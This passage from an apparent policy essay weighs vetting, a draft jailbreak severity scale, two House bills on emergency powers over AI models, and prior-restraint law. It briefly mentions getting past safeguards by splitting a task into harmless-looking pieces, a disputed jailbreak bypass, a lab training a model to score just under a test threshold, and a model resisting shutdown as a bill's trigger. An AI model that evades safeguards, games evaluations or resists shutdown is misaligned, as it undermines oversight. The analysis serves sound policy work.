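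A limit on one capability applies equally to a Russian officer and a teenager in Ohio. Attackers can get around it by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces, as testers did with Fable 5.1. It also blocks professionals, who can regain the capability through vetted access.

Vetting can also let attackers through. In the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, suppose that 20,000 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones ask for high-risk help. A flat limit blocks them all. Suppose vetting clears the people behind 15,000 of the harmless requests and, by mistake, those behind five of the harmful ones. That is 3,000 harmless requests answered for each harmful one. If mistakenly blocking a request costs a dollar, vetting is better than the flat limit only when the average harmful request does less than $3,000 of damage. Blocking a defender can cost far more than a dollar,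 but a few attackers who pass vetting can do more harm than thousands of professionals gain.

An identity check is less demanding than vetting. It establishes only who a user is, not whether they are trustworthy, but it makes it harder for banned users to return under another name. If the check applied only to high-risk requests, most users would never encounter it.

### Scoring a jailbreak

An emergency order needs a way to measure how serious the emergency is. In June, officials and Anthropic argued about whether the bypass was serious, but they had not agreed on what "serious" meant. On June 30, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the group modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use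 to rate flaws in ordinary software.

The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor adds up scores on four axes:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has;
- breadth: how many distinct targets or kinds of attack it works on;
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack;
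- discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. Today it would be rated zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

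Neither side has published a full score for the June bypass, but their descriptions allow a rough one.

| Axis | Anthropic's description | Officials' description |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because weaker models did the same tasks | High, because the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable |
| Breadth | Several minor flaws and one exploit demonstration | The model's full hacking abilities |
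| Ease of weaponisation | Little public detail | Little public detail |
| Discoverability | Low, if only Amazon's researchers had it | Higher, if a China-linked group had it too |

The score depends on how much capability the bypass added, which is disputed. If the technique gave access only to what Kimi K2.7 could already do, the bypass is CJS-0, even if every intelligence service knew about it. If it gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, it would score high on the first two axes, and the suspected Chinese use would make it worse. Most of the public dispute is about who refused to fix what on that Friday, which doesn't affect the score.

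Some officials would reject the scale because it assumes that controls should be based on incremental risk rather than capability. The scale can also miss risk that builds up gradually. If five labs in turn each release a slightly better model, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little, but attackers end up able to do far more than when they started. Several of the companies drafting the scale also sell models that it would rate, which is a good reason to have government testers do the scoring.

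After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the details as an early draft and invited criticism. It also began taking reports of possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The lab committed to starting provisional fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as any that attackers are already using against power grids. The draft contains no guidance on what a government should do at each level. Neither of the two main House bills on emergency powers, both introduced later in July, adopts the draft.

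### A power to block, in writing

Two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the government to have a power of this kind. He compared frontier models to airliners, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He wants outside testers to assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, subject to "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

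The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay sets out those protections as options:

- An agency would have to sue before it could impose a remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the danger.
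- It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, whoever made them.

OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days earlier. Under that plan, the outside evaluator could not block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, whatever law the president relies on. It worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's in which his family had invested. The president could veto an override, because since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law. A restriction that lapsed unless Congress approved it would avoid that problem.

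Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 include some of these ideas. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | June 12 letter | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk that military-intelligence users abroad get the model; control of emerging technology | Imminent risk of an incident with more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage | An incident that has happened, such as a model resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million |
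| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| Possible scope | All foreign persons | Particular people, uses or channels, or the whole model | Anything from suspending one account to a shutdown |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None |
| Appeal | No special procedure | Hearing at the department, then a federal district court | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
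| Top civil penalty for defiance | Set by export law | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been law on June 12 and Lutnick had served a provisional order that day. He would first have had to give Anthropic a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why the danger left no time. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing at once, he would have had to decide by July 12, show the lab the information he relied on and bear the burden of proof. The order would have ended a week after his decision, or on July 27 at the latest, unless he replaced it with a final one. For a final order, he would have had to publish written findings and explain any redactions. Every order must also state what would end it.

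The bill is a large improvement on a private letter with no end date, but it would not have led to quick judicial review. Courts could not review a provisional order in the ordinary way until a final one replaced it. The actual controls lasted 18 days, so they could have ended before that happened. The bill also leaves the decision with the official who sent the June letter, and it does not require him to treat comparable labs alike.

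On the public evidence, Lutnick would have struggled to meet the bill's test, because a few known flaws and an exploit that small models can write do not suggest a billion-dollar incident. But the bill's drafting would have complicated Anthropic's best argument. The bill excludes information that is already public, but only if it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Another clause, on help with weapons, covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". A court might therefore have to decide whether an answer from Kimi K2.7 counts as public.

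The bill would make its procedure the only way any official, including the president, may limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A lab could sue over any other limit imposed for that reason. This would only partly solve the problem, because an official who gives a different reason can argue that the clause doesn't apply. Lutnick's stated concern, for example, was diversion to foreign military intelligence.

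The AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered the Amazon bypass, because none of the incidents it lists had occurred. It may not cover the Hugging Face break-in either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, where the break-in began. The text Lieu posted is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain the mismatch. The FRONTIER Act does cover a lab's internal use of a model, but only above a high threshold of harm.

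Neither bill had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a committee hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by then his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill, partly so that it would displace only weaker state laws, and that she might go ahead without him. Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends in early January. If the bills haven't passed by then, both would have to be reintroduced.

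Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. In September he signed a largely voluntary accord with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

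### When is a licence a prior restraint?

If courts treat a model or its answers as speech, any power to stop a release has to comply with the First Amendment. American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop expression in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government cited national security.

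A licence to speak is also a prior restraint, which the Supreme Court allows only with safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court held that a state board that reviews films before cinemas can show them must decide quickly, and that if it wants to ban a film, it must itself go to court and prove its case. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down an ordinance that set no fixed standards for when a mayor could refuse permits for newspaper racks. If AI models are speech, a secret framework for releasing them would have the same defect.

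The closest precedent comes from encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rules were a prior restraint and lacked the procedural safeguards that *Freedman* requires. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting code that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the code did rather than any idea it expressed.

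On that reasoning, a rule against models writing working exploits would probably survive a constitutional challenge, but a rule about political opinions would not. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, which would be very hard to defend. Publishing weights resembles publishing Bernstein's code more than running a hosted service does, so the constitutional objection may be strongest for open-weight models. Those are also the models for which review before release makes the most technical sense.

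Anthropic's court-enforcement option fits *Freedman* better than the FRONTIER Act does, because it requires the agency to sue. Under the bill, the lab has to sue, and can do so only after a delay. A lab could immediately challenge the law itself as unconstitutional, but one that believed the secretary was punishing it for criticism might have to wait. The bill's requirement that large labs register by filing a statement and paying a fee is easier to defend, because officials have no discretion to refuse.

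### Objections and replies

A government could publish the abilities that count, the deadlines and the route of appeal, and keep the test questions secret, as the US did for encryption. The published criteria could show attackers what a classifier lets through, but attackers can already test a public model by sending it requests, and Anthropic publishes a list of what Fable blocks. A harder problem is that a lab could train a model to score just under a threshold, so the government would need to change the questions often.

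Legislation is slow, as Amodei concedes, so a statute should fix only what will rarely need changing, such as who decides and how a lab appeals, and let an agency update the rest. The FRONTIER Act, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, only partly does this, because officials can raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. In its framework, Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations and expects a later switch to one based on models' abilities. Lieu's bill has officials revise its definitions every year.

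Large firms cope with vetting and testing more easily than small ones. A security company has lawyers and approved networks to show an assessor, while our programmer has a laptop and a record of good repairs. The foundations that support open-source software could vouch for people like her. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a related complaint about labs, arguing that Amodei's plan would protect established companies. It likens such rules to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. Size thresholds partly address this complaint. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires regular outside assessments only of labs with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But such thresholds don't help a large company that publishes its weights, and they exempt a small lab even if its model is dangerous.

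Identity checks reduce privacy, and the people who need anonymity are often harmless, such as a journalist studying spyware or a maintainer who works under a pseudonym. An outside company could confirm a user's identity to the lab and then delete the document, but someone would still have a record linking a name to a sensitive request. Attackers can also buy access from people who passed the check. Identity checks are easiest to justify for a small class of requests, such as those for working exploits, and hard to justify for opening an account.

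Some critics say no access rule can work once weights spread, and they are largely right about abilities that a free model already offers. For newer abilities, a restriction can still delay access by a few months, so it should end when the closed models lose their lead. The severity scale adjusts for this automatically, since a jailbreak's score falls as free tools improve. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to lift an order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require him to compare the model with what anyone can download. The second half of Anthropic's framework covers measures that would help wherever an attack came from, including stockpiles and stronger infrastructure. These take years to build, much longer than any lead measured so far.
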